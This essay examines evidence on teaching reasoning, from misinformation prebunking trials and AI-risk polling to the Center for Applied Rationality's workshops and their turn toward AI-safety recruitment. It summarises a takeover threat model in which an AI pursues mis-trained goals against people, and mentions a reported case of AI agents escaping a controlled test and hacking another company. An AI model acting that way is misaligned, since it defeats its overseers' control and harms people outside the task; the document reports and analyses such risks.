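An app like this records progress automatically, but the records are hard to interpret. Users who do badly may give up, as some of LessWrong's readers may have. Those who stay, like Alpert and Raiffa's subjects, are tested on the same kind of question they practised on. Clearer Thinking has also run randomised experiments, including one on ways to form a daily habit, but that one tested instrumental rationality.

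### What a ninety-second video can teach

The best controlled evidence on teaching a wide public comes from research on misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested prebunking, which shows people a manipulative technique in a harmless form before they encounter it in real use, as a vaccine does with a virus. The researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The video on false dichotomies uses a *Star Wars* line in which a character says that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy.

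In six experiments with about 6,500 people in total, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either one of these videos or a neutral one about freezer burn. Everyone then judged invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. Those who had watched the relevant video were better at recognising it and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers one question within a day. The share who picked the right technique was about 5 percentage points higher than in a control group. The effect is small, but an advertisement that millions of people can see is a cheap way to achieve it.

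The effect can fade within two days. Capewell and colleagues (2024) tested people 48 hours after they watched a video. Those who had only watched it did no better than the control group. Those who had also taken a test right after watching beat the control group by 0.42 standard deviations, which puts their average member ahead of about two-thirds of the control group. The immediate test had apparently served as practice, so a study that tests people twice can overstate how long the effect of a video alone lasts.

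Other results are more encouraging. In five experiments with nearly 12,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text and video lessons could still work after a month, and that reminders helped. Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) showed a 19-second video on Instagram and reported a gain of 21 points on a question about emotional manipulation, with some effect up to five months later. Both studies tested whether people could recognize a technique that the lesson had described, which is close to the easiest kind of transfer.

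People who get better at recognising manipulation may also become more suspicious of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on prebunking games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. The same could happen with warnings about AI. "Stop building this or everyone will die" uses emotional language and offers only two choices, so a viewer who has learned to spot those techniques might reject it for its style, even though its truth depends on facts about AI that lessons on manipulation don't cover.

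### Arguing the conclusion directly

Yudkowsky eventually made that argument to the public in nearly those words. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the training of the largest AI systems. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put communication and policy ahead of technical research, which had gone too slowly. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller for readers with no background in AI or the Sequences.

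Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these goals will probably differ from what the engineers wanted, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and people still invented contraception. They argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue its odd goals with resources that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them. Engineers couldn't learn from this failure, because nobody would survive it. They therefore want an international ban on building such systems.

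Much of the disagreement is about that last step. Critics expect companies to find and fix problems as AI systems gradually get stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on an AI too weak to take over may fail on the first one that can. A reader can accept their account of training and still reject the claim in the book's title over this point.

The book departs from the 2009 plan, in which people would first learn to reason and then reach the conclusion themselves. In Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes, a reader who stops at this book is like someone who has read only one arguer's page. The argument may still be right, but if it convinces her, that is little evidence of how well she reasons.

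### Did public concern move?

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported. In mid-2025, before the book came out, another YouGov poll found that concern had grown since March. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, down from 45%.

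Changes in reasoning skill are an unlikely explanation. Concern fell by ten points in twenty months, and it's hard to believe that liberals learned to weigh evidence in that time while conservatives didn't. Politics may account for some of the split. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views on AI don't closely follow party.

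The book can't have had much effect by reaching readers one at a time, because one percentage point of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, far more than usually buy a serious work of non-fiction. It could have had a larger effect through press coverage or a few influential readers, but these polls didn't ask who had heard of it. About five weeks after publication, a Yahoo/YouGov survey found that 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Most also thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. Given the size of the two majorities, at least a tenth of the public must have held both views. The views aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine less intelligent than people could still launch missiles, but people who held both had not taken in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about machines more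 capable than people.

Events are a more likely explanation for public concern about AI. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and in September researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. It also found that 39% thought AI was bad for society, up from 36% in August, though a three-point rise could be chance in a sample of 1,277 people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

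Almost one in four adults in Britain told the polling firm Opinium that they had cut back on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The poll shows why argument and events are hard to separate, since the September news was largely about people making the argument.

How many people report concern depends heavily on the question, so comparing polls with different wording can suggest almost any trend. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Within about a week of that poll, one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 26% who chose "moderate",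 according to the breakdown in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

None of these surveys tested how well people reason. The closest is a 2024 result reported by MarketingProfs, in which 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. But people rated their own knowledge, and those who already worry about AI may read more about it. A better study would follow the same people for several years, give them reasoning problems and ask what they had read and heard about AI.

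We also can't tell from people's concern what they will do. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Based on Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, scope neglect could explain the gap. Voters may also doubt that any politician can help, or expect the extinction to be centuries away. In either case, they would have good reason to vote on more immediate issues, such as food prices.

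## The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops and their measured effects

CFAR taught people in person, a couple of dozen at a time. From 2012 to 2020, it ran about sixty retreats of at least four days each. At 25 participants per retreat, that would be about 1,500 places.

When CFAR revived its workshops in 2025 after a break of about five years, it kept the old format. About 25 guests arrive on a Wednesday evening and stay for four and a half days with five instructors and a few volunteers. Most of them share bedrooms in one large house. They practise in pairs during classes and keep talking over meals and into the evening. CFAR likes this length partly because people take about two days to get used to a group of strangers, which leaves two and a half for more serious conversation. From 2012 to 2020 a workshop cost $3,900, and guests who later decided it hadn't been worth it could ask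 for a refund.

Sabien (2021) wrote *Participant Handbook* for people who had already taken the classes. He graded each class by how well supported it was, from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". A class could be "anecdotally strong" with little or no formal research behind it if CFAR had refined it using participants' feedback. Many of the thirteen core classes are about getting things done, such as organising a routine or doing something uncomfortable, and fewer are about finding out what is true.

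### What the classes taught

A trigger-action plan ties a small action to something a person is sure to notice. She chooses a goal, finds a trigger that will occur anyway, decides what to do when it does, and rehearses the link. *Trigger-Action Planning*, an online version of the handbook's chapter, gives the example of someone who wants more exercise but always heads straight for the lift at work. Her trigger is the feel of the metal door handle, and her action is to look at the stairs. She rehearses by closing her eyes and imagining the whole sequence ten times.

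The trigger has to be precise, because "when I go into the building" is easy to miss. The action is just to look at the stairs, which takes no willpower and reminds her that she has a choice. CFAR used to suggest taking the stairs, but chose this smaller action after learning from participants that some had trained themselves to feel guilty in the lift instead. If she looks at the stairs for two weeks and never climbs them, forgetfulness isn't the problem and she needs a different technique.

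CFAR's class on trigger-action planning has the best support in published psychology. Psychologists call these plans implementation intentions. A review of 94 studies with 8,461 people found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, which puts the average person who made such a plan ahead of about 74% of those who didn't. Sabien therefore gave the class his top grade. But the plans in that research typically name the behaviour itself, whereas CFAR came to prefer a reminder to consider it, so the evidence supports the original technique better than CFAR's version. The research also concerns whether people do what they intended, which is instrumental rationality. The trigger can be a thought, so someone who notices herself looking for reasons to dismiss a critic could take that as a cue to ask what she would expect to see if the critic were right. The results for health and personal goals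 don't show that this would make her beliefs more accurate.

The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the intuitive sense of what will happen next, which people use to catch a falling pen or to see that a friend is upset. CFAR taught people to use it deliberately, mainly through an exercise called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law.

Suppose a man plans to finish his tax return this month by working on it every Sunday. He imagines that the month is over and the return isn't done, and asks himself how surprised he is. If he isn't very surprised, he asks what went wrong, and realizes he never got a form from a former employer. He writes to the employer today and adds this step to the plan. Then he imagines failing again, and remembers that his sister is visiting on two of the Sundays. He keeps revising the plan until failure would shock him.

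Murphyjitsu adapts published work. In 1989, psychologists found that people who imagined an outcome as having already happened thought of more plausible ways it could come about than people who considered it as a possibility. The decision researcher Gary Klein used the same idea in "premortems", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. But thinking of more reasons for failure doesn't necessarily mean failing less often, and Murphyjitsu's rule of repeating the exercise until failure would be shocking is less closely based on the research.

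The technique also depends on experience. Sabien wrote that the inner simulator learns from examples and is terrible with large numbers, as in the experiment on saving birds. The technique should therefore help more with planning the Sundays in a month than with judging whether AI will kill everyone, because nobody has experience of such an event.

Double crux is a conversation method in which two people who disagree look for a fact that would change both their minds. A crux for one person is a claim that her opinion rests on, so that she would change the opinion if the claim turned out false. Take a couple who disagree about buying a car:

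1. They make the disagreement concrete. They are deciding whether to buy a used car this spring, rather than whether cars are worth having.
2. Each looks for cruxes. She wants the car because she thinks they would need it at least twice a week. He opposes it because he thinks they would hardly use it and taxis would be cheaper.
3. They look for overlap. Both opinions depend on how often they would use a car, so this is the double crux.
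4. They test it in imagination. He pictures a month with ten trips and finds that he still doesn't want the car, because he dreads looking for somewhere to park.
5. They repeat the process with parking included, then record their trips for a month and check the local parking permits.

Even if two people still disagree after a double crux, each knows more about why the other disagrees. CFAR also taught a solitary version, internal double crux, for conflicts between a person's own motives.

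CFAR invented double crux. Sabien's reading list for it includes research on why people become defensive and Robert Aumann's theorem that, under certain assumptions, ideal reasoners with the same information should agree. None of this tests whether pairs who use the method end up with more accurate beliefs than pairs who just talk. A trial would need questions with known answers, because two people can agree on something false.

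### The 2015 study

CFAR's fullest published attempt to measure its results is *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by its research associate Dan Keys. It compares participants' self-reports from shortly before a workshop with their self-reports about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey and attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 also completed the second, an average of 361 days after the first. Their average age at the start was about 27.

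The table lists every result in his summary, from largest to smallest. The effect size d is the average change, measured in standard deviations of the pre-workshop scores. Positive numbers are improvements, and "significant" means a change at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real change.

| Measure | d | Significant? | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
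| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes | CFAR |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes | CFAR |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes | CFAR |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes | CFAR |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes | CFAR |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes | Established |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | Yes | CFAR |
| Efficiency while working | 0.21 | No | CFAR |
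| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes | Established |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No | Established |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Yes | Established |
| Belief in one's ability to solve problems | 0.16 | Yes | Established |
| Satisfaction with romantic life | 0.15 | Yes | CFAR |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes | Established |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | Yes | Established |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No | CFAR |
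| Social support | 0.11 | No | CFAR |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | No | Established |
| Belief that one can change ("growth mindset") | 0.07 | No | Established |
| Income | 0.05 | No | CFAR |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No | CFAR |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No | Established |
| Perfectionism to please others | −0.07 | No | Established |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No | CFAR |

Thirteen of the 24 changes were significant, when only one or two would be expected by chance, so people did answer differently a year later. But the five largest gains were all on questions that CFAR wrote itself, and the largest gain on an established scale was 0.24. CFAR's questions may have been closer to what it taught, as one would want. They may also have made it easier for graduates to recognise the approved answer and give it.

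The table barely covers epistemic rationality, the part that matters most for the AI safety strategy. Keys said CFAR wanted to improve people's beliefs and their impact on the world, but this study didn't focus on either. It did include questions on four reasoning errors. To avoid practice effects, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which left few answers to compare. On three of the errors (poor calibration, being swayed by an irrelevant number, and giving different answers to the same question in different formats), the participants as a whole showed no significant bias, so there was nothing for the workshop to reduce.

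The fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Anne's marital status isn't given, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Of the half of participants tested before the workshop, 34% got this right, compared with 43% of the half tested afterwards. With about 60 people in each half, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 9 points, as much as the whole gain. CFAR would have needed something like 450 people in each half to reliably detect a real improvement of that size. The result therefore gives very little reason to think the training improved reasoning, though it doesn't show that the training failed.

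### Would they have improved anyway?

Keys had no control group, so he couldn't compare participants with similar people who went a year without a workshop. Romantic satisfaction, for example, rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship grew from 58% to 67%. It hardly changed among those with partners or among those without. Some single people in their twenties find a partner within a year without attending a workshop.

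He looked for signs of this kind of growth. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, compared with the 0.24 he found. If participants had all been improving steadily, those who took the second survey after a longer gap should have gained more than those who took it sooner, but they had not. These checks make steady growth an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out a burst of change that began before the workshop. A person who pays $3,900 to learn to run her life better may already have decided to change it, and without the workshop might have hired a coach or left her job.

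People may also sign up when they feel unusually stuck, and then recover. Keys asked colleagues to rate whether participants tended to arrive at a low point in their lives (−10) or a high point (10), and the five who answered gave an average of 0.4. Five guesses are too few to settle the question, but many participants booked months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey.

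Drop-out is a smaller problem. If the 31% who didn't answer had not changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the largest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic. He pressed the participants of two workshops until 88% had replied, and their average gain on a combined measure of the outcomes that had improved matched that of the whole sample.

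Self-report is a harder problem, because a workshop can change which answer seems admirable. Among the questions about projects, the largest increase was in planning for obstacles, a habit that CFAR taught directly. A graduate might plan no more than before but be more aware that she should. Keys advised readers to put less weight on this item and on the question about emotions, which belong to the measures with the two largest effects in the table. More concrete measures, such as income and hours worked, did not improve. Income changes slowly, though, and the question covered the previous 365 days, so people who answered six months after the workshop were partly reporting earnings from before it.

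The averages also cannot reveal rare harm. In 2025 CFAR advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to consult a psychiatrist first, because there was some evidence that workshops like its own could trigger an episode. Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, replied to the announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going because he didn't trust some of the organisers to look after participants. He gave few details and thought that at least 95% of past participants had not had a problem. If one participant in fifty had come to serious harm, the 196 people in the 2015 study would have included about four of them, who would probably have been among the least willing to fill in another form for CFAR.

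### Random admission and reports from friends

CFAR had randomised admission once, in a small 2012 trial. Keys wrote that it found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems, but he gave neither the number of participants nor a full list of results. He cautioned that the trial had few participants and many outcomes, which makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the effects that reach statistical significance. Both gains appeared again in the 2015 study, at 0.13 and 0.16, but this is weak confirmation because that study had no control group.

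He did not repeat the lottery, because it would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year. An organisation with more applicants than places would lose little by this, since it has to turn people away anyway, but CFAR doesn't seem to have been in that position. In *Metrics and Milestones*, a plan for a grant, CFAR expected that without the money its executives would spend much of their time selling places.

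Random admission would not have solved the problem of self-report either, because only attendees would have learned what to say. Keys's remedy was for CFAR to survey two friends of each participant before the workshop and again about a year later. In the 2015 report he wrote that the data were almost complete and promised the results, but CFAR does not appear to have published them. They would be stronger evidence than most of the table, since a friend has less reason to exaggerate the workshop's benefits, though friends can judge whether someone gets things done more easily than whether his beliefs have become more accurate.

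### The argument over a standard test

In *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong user asked why CFAR didn't use established tests to track its graduates, and suggested two. One was a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which include conscientiousness and emotional stability. The other was Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test based on visual patterns. The user argued that if a workshop greatly changed how people think, their scores on both tests should change.

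The user was objecting to "increase in expected impact", a measure CFAR had devised. In May 2016 CFAR surveyed its alumni, and staff read each reply to judge whether the person was now on a high-impact path, whether that path was much better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They judged that 18% of those surveyed met all three conditions. The user pointed out that this relied on people's memories of how they had changed, and that nobody could compare the result with other courses because only CFAR used the measure. The score also depended on the staff's views about which careers matter, so a workshop could raise it just by persuading participants to adopt those views.

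Keys told the user that the 2015 study had included the Big Five. Another reader objected to Raven's test, saying that almost every attempt to raise the kind of intelligence it measures through training has failed. Keys agreed that the test was a poor fit, because someone could become extraordinarily resourceful without scoring any higher on it.

He also explained why standard measures were little use for improving the workshops. He knew of no test that closely matched what CFAR meant by rationality. The results arrived months after a workshop, couldn't show which class had made the difference, and were too noisy. Going by the 2015 figures, even if all 25 guests at a workshop answered both surveys, chance would typically shift their average gain in conscientiousness by about 0.12, half the gain Keys found. An instructor who revised a class and checked whether scores improved at the next workshop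 would mostly be reacting to chance.

These are good reasons not to adjust a class according to personality scores, but weaker reasons not to test whether the whole programme improves people's judgment, because CFAR could pool data from several workshops, as Keys did in 2015 and said he was doing again. It could also have given the same forecasting questions to graduates and people still waiting for a place, then compared their Brier scores, the measure its slogan "Brier-boosting" referred to. Forecasts take time to resolve and cover only part of good reasoning, but graduates can't improve their scores by knowing which answers CFAR would like.

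In its grant plan, CFAR promised to devise clear metrics within six months and publish them within twelve. It listed participants' satisfaction, their efforts to do good, their personal effectiveness, the impressions of alumni and donors, and its own efficiency, such as the staff hours needed to run a workshop. These are reasonable things for a charity to track, but none measures whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

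During CFAR's public question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), the LessWrong writer Ben Pace complained that the staff rarely wrote down what they had learned in a form that others could check. He described a co-founder who said that a mental technique had changed his life and seemed puzzled when someone asked for evidence beyond how much better he felt. Even when such a report is sincere, outsiders can't tell whether it is mistaken.

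A staff member answered that CFAR was "in the business of helping create scientists, more than the business of doing science". That is a fair account of its job, but a school for scientists still needs some way to tell whether its graduates do better science because of its training. Salamon mentioned AI safety researchers who partly credited CFAR for how they worked, which is the same kind of evidence as testimony from readers of the Sequences. In its 2025 announcement, CFAR listed the question of what data to collect among its "unsolved puzzles" and asked readers for suggestions.

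## How the workshops became recruitment for AI safety

CFAR may have struggled to settle on a measure partly because its staff, donors and guests wanted different things from the workshops. In public it was roughly cause-neutral: it taught people to reason and left them to decide which problems to work on. But Salamon had AI in mind from the start. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she recalled working on CFAR from 2012, at first on Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people who worried about AI a community where they would feel less alone. Until 2020, a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way.

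Not everyone on the staff shared this motive. One former instructor told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She could see that some colleagues had come to CFAR to reduce existential risk, but that wasn't why she worked there.

### The announcement of December 2016

In December 2016, Salamon made the priority public. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* argues that the main limit on AI safety was the field's "collective epistemology", or how well its members worked out the truth together, and that a shortage of people who said they supported AI safety mattered less. Suppose ten researchers understand why a certain kind of AI would be dangerous, and they recruit ninety more who have learned only the conclusion. The field is now ten times as large, but when companies start building a different kind of AI, the ninety can't tell whether the old argument still applies.

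CFAR would therefore concentrate on the small number of people working on existential risk, and try to improve how they reasoned, both individually and as a group. Salamon's list of people to reach began with graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI. Her argument is plausible for a young field without settled methods, though it was also convenient for an organisation that sold training in reasoning.

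Workshops for the general public would continue. Salamon wrote that an independent community of people interested in reasoning was good for the methods, and that CFAR still needed the income.

Her slogan, "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", drew two technical objections. A higher Brier score means worse forecasts, so boosting it is the wrong goal. The more serious objection was that the score hardly distinguishes one small probability from another. If two people give an event probabilities of 1% and one in a million, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.999998, a difference of 0.02. With forecasts of 50% and 40%, the difference would be 0.11. Yet the one-in-a-million forecast was 10,000 times lower than the 1% forecast, and the person who made it would have spent far less on precautions.

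The reader who raised this preferred the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the forecasts of 50% and 40% score 0.69 and 0.92, while those of 1% and one in a million score 4.6 and 13.8. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score when training people to think about rare catastrophes.

### Would a declared cause bend the teaching?

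The most thorough objection to the new focus came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of CFAR's first programmes in 2011. He thought cause neutrality protected the methods. If staff had officially decided that AI risk mattered most, and spent their working days and evenings with people who agreed, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the ways of reasoning that led to that view.

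The workshops could become recruitment for AI safety without any dishonesty. Instructors might try twenty exercises, none of which makes anyone's beliefs more accurate. By chance, some would leave people more interested in AI safety and others less interested. If the instructors kept the five after which guests seemed to be "getting it", they would end up with a course that pushes people towards AI safety, and they may sincerely believe that it teaches clear thinking.

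The lawyer also pointed out that outsiders can't easily check progress on AI risk. Anyone can look up the average global temperature, and someone who has worked against nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a single warhead knows the work isn't going well. But only technical experts could judge whether AI had become safer. If CFAR trained those experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, he doubted that many of them would tell CFAR it was failing.

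He had no objection to some seminars for AI researchers, but he opposed devoting all of CFAR's effort to AI safety instead of half, because CFAR would lose what it could learn from people with other interests. Another reader replied that full commitment has a benefit apart from the number of seminars. If everyone in a group knows that everyone else is dedicated to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on each other. That helps a group act on a conclusion, but it doesn't help the group notice if the conclusion is wrong.

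Someone else suggested having two organisations, one for reasoning in general and one for AI safety, with the first keeping CFAR's name. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for both. Galef was about to start Convergence, a small project under CFAR that would run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and universities. The project would take no position on AI.

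Two donors reacted immediately to the change, saying that they would stop giving or probably would. A guest who had enjoyed a workshop that May wrote that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least "pretends to be separate". The guest was sceptical of MIRI's work and embarrassed by AI safety's reputation. A course about reasoning could reach such people when a course about AI could not.

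### Workshops that helped MIRI hire

CFAR ran programmes for people who might do technical work on AI, including one for MIRI's summer fellows. From 2018 to 2020 it also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, partly to help MIRI recruit. A member of the workshop staff recalled that the organisers were open about this on the website, and that all or most guests had done a technical interview before they came.

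By the same account, the workshop was a continuation of the interview. Staff and guests assessed each other, and newcomers picked up the habits of MIRI and the community around it. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, a practice in which group members talk about what they are feeling towards one another in that moment. This made selection awkward, because staff might spend several days in deeply personal conversation with someone and then decide in a short meeting to reject him. The staff member thought the staff had handled this well overall, and knew of no guest whom they had exploited or mistreated.

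In *Comment reply* (2022), a long post on why CFAR's methods had not got further, Salamon criticised how the need to recruit had affected her own behaviour. Guests couldn't directly judge the research that MIRI kept secret, so she wanted them to judge it by how well she and her colleagues seemed to think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She offered opinions on AI alignment when she could defend them as Yudkowsky's likely view or the correct one, but often kept quiet about her own ideas if they might look foolish or contradicted MIRI's views. She also chose some classes to make the staff look competent.

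At the time she thought of this as giving people true evidence about MIRI, but she later saw that she had started from wanting them to trust it. Yudkowsky's essay about the diamond describes the same mistake, since the clever arguer also tells no lies and only chooses which signs to mention. Someone who watched the staff for four days and never heard them ask a basic question would have overestimated how much the staff knew about machine learning. The workshop also became a worse place to think, because guests are less likely to admit confusion when their hosts never do.

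### Internal double crux on AI risk

Internal double crux, which Salamon invented, is the clearest example of how recruitment shaped a technique. She took many people through a roughly ninety-minute version on whether AI risk is real. It was for people who could follow the argument but didn't feel it. They might agree that an AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone, and still live as though the next thirty years would be much like the last thirty.

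The person holds a conversation between these two sides of herself:

1. One side states the abstract case that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. The other says what she actually expects to see happen. It can question the case at any level, including whether a word like "AI" refers to anything definite.
3. Each side responds to what the other has said, so that knowledge held by either can influence both.
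4. She continues until she reaches a view that all of her accepts.

Salamon got the idea partly from the way mathematically minded people read textbooks. A reader may confirm that a proof is sound and still not find the theorem obvious. The reader then goes back and forth between the proof and their intuition until they can see at a glance why the theorem must be true.

A textbook reader has a proof, so if her intuition disagrees with it, her intuition is wrong and should change. But nobody has a proof that AI will be catastrophic, or that it won't. A person's gut feeling about AI may come from ignorance, since she has never seen a machine more capable than people. It may also contain real knowledge, such as a memory of how often confident predictions about technology have failed. An exercise that works like studying a proof will tend to favour whichever side can put its case into words.

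Salamon came to think that people's verbal reasoning often overpowered the less verbal parts of their minds, even when it was mistaken. Her example is a man she calls Bob, who had badly burnt out while working directly on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about this, and he went back to the work. About a year later he burnt out badly again.

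Bob's reluctance was evidence that the work would burn him out again, and it did. If the exercise had combined everything he knew, his worry should still have affected his decision, perhaps by leading him to work fewer hours or choose a different job. But this is one story, told from memory, and Bob might have gone back and burnt out again without the exercise. Salamon wrote that she had several similar stories about different people and inner conflicts. Together they convinced her that people often used the technique to talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe.

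An experiment could test this with questions that have known answers. Suppose researchers find 100 people whose gut feeling conflicts with a verbal argument, and the argument is right in 60 of the cases. After the exercise, 90% side with the argument, whether or not it is right. That gives 54 correct answers where the argument was right (0.9 × 60) and 4 where it was wrong (0.1 × 40), or 58 in all. If everyone had skipped the exercise and trusted the argument, 60 would have been correct. Yet nearly all the participants would feel that they had resolved something, so a survey of them would make the exercise look successful.

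Salamon wanted to win people over only by improving their epistemic rationality, and had not set out to build a tool for persuading them. But she wrote that she featured the exercise prominently in the programmes for computer scientists and MIRI's fellows largely because it often seemed to persuade people.

### Why the methods did not get further

*Comment reply* puts much of the blame on weak feedback from real problems. Staff kept a class in the curriculum if they were personally convinced of it, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the changes. Instructors too rarely asked whether a class had helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. Salamon called this "guessing the student's password", meaning looking for whatever makes students respond.

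Yudkowsky had proposed years earlier, as a safeguard, that every teacher of rationality have a serious occupation in another field and earn at least as much respect for achievements there as for teaching. Salamon thought such checks are hard to keep up because they slow an instructor down and make the results less predictable. They also do little to make a class exciting. An instructor who tests her techniques on difficult problems will have fewer to show than a colleague who skips the testing, and the colleague will get more of the group's attention.

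Salamon had hoped that the goal of AI safety would keep CFAR honest, since a person who badly wants humanity to survive should want techniques that work. It didn't, because nobody could find out in time whether a technique had made AI safer. But the staff could find out within days whether a guest was considering a career in AI safety, was impressed by them, and seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon wrote that these signals shaped which techniques she liked and taught, although she had told herself and others not to persuade people of anything.

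The guests' own goals were not a much better test. Many wanted to improve their careers, relationships or public speaking. In such areas, people can often get a feeling of progress by influencing others or talking themselves into things. Salamon contrasted these areas with mathematics, programming and woodwork, where what someone is trying to build either works or doesn't. Even science is only a partial exception, because doing good science is different from having a reputation for it.

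CFAR did sometimes get the better kind of feedback. Salamon found the programmes that supported MIRI's research fruitful at times, and she came to think more highly of one technique, Focusing, because it had helped with concrete research. In Focusing, which the philosopher Eugene Gendlin developed, a person attends to a vague sense that something is off and tries out descriptions until one fits. In the discussion below *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon recalled that Edward Kmett had a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for some time when he tried the class on Focusing for research. This is only an anecdote, but a researcher who has been stuck on a problem for a long time can judge fairly well whether he has made progress.

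Salamon called her account guesswork and spoke only for herself. It deserves some weight because it goes against her interest and describes decisions she made herself. But she had no records showing how many techniques CFAR kept for the wrong reasons, or whether more careful testing would have produced better ones. The techniques might have stayed weak anyway if good judgment is hard to teach.

Salamon's account largely supports the lawyer's prediction. He feared what would happen once CFAR adopted AI safety as its official cause, but most of the pressures she described would have existed even if CFAR had stayed neutral in public. She and most of the donors already cared about AI more than anything else, so CFAR's income would have been much the same. It would also still have been tempted to keep whatever its students enjoyed. An outside test of the guests' judgment would have been a better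 safeguard, and CFAR could have used one under either policy.

### Reports of harm, and what defenders say

People who worked at CFAR or attended its events have described several kinds of harm, mostly in online discussions. These are personal accounts, and people who were there disagree about them.

Salamon wrote that many of the staff worked more than sixty hours a week, and she compared them to a touring band whose members are exhausted but have to keep performing. She now regrets some of the ways they used invasive psychological techniques on each other. She thinks such techniques are "iffy at best" for helping a colleague push himself harder on a project that the person using them cares about. In *Comment reply*, she explained that this goes wrong when a group believes that certain people can fix psychological problems and that whatever gets in the way of the cause is probably such a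 problem, because those in charge can then put pressure on the private workings of someone's mind.

Sabien made the most serious accusation about the treatment of participants. He wrote that some staff members had agendas, often unstated, and that a participant's interests might come second, third or lower for them. He thought the old workshops were not careful enough, and that in one crucial respect the organisers were not even trying to be. Salamon rejected this, writing that she had always felt a duty of care and that when she had an aim, such as recruiting someone for AI safety, she generally told the person. She admitted a different mistake, which concerned how the group as a whole influenced its members' beliefs.

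Sabien said he was being as specific as he could under constraints he would have preferred not to have, and one reader replied that a charge without details is impossible to resolve. Sabien's comment had a score of −2 after 18 people had voted. He argued that this showed an almost even split, as one would expect if something had hurt a minority and left most people untouched. One would also expect an even split if readers were guessing which of two people to believe, so the votes are weak evidence either way.

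Salamon wrote that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of at least four and a half days, and that she knew of two who had full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after the event. Both had apparently had milder episodes before, and one had taken cannabis that another guest supplied without the staff's knowledge. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended.

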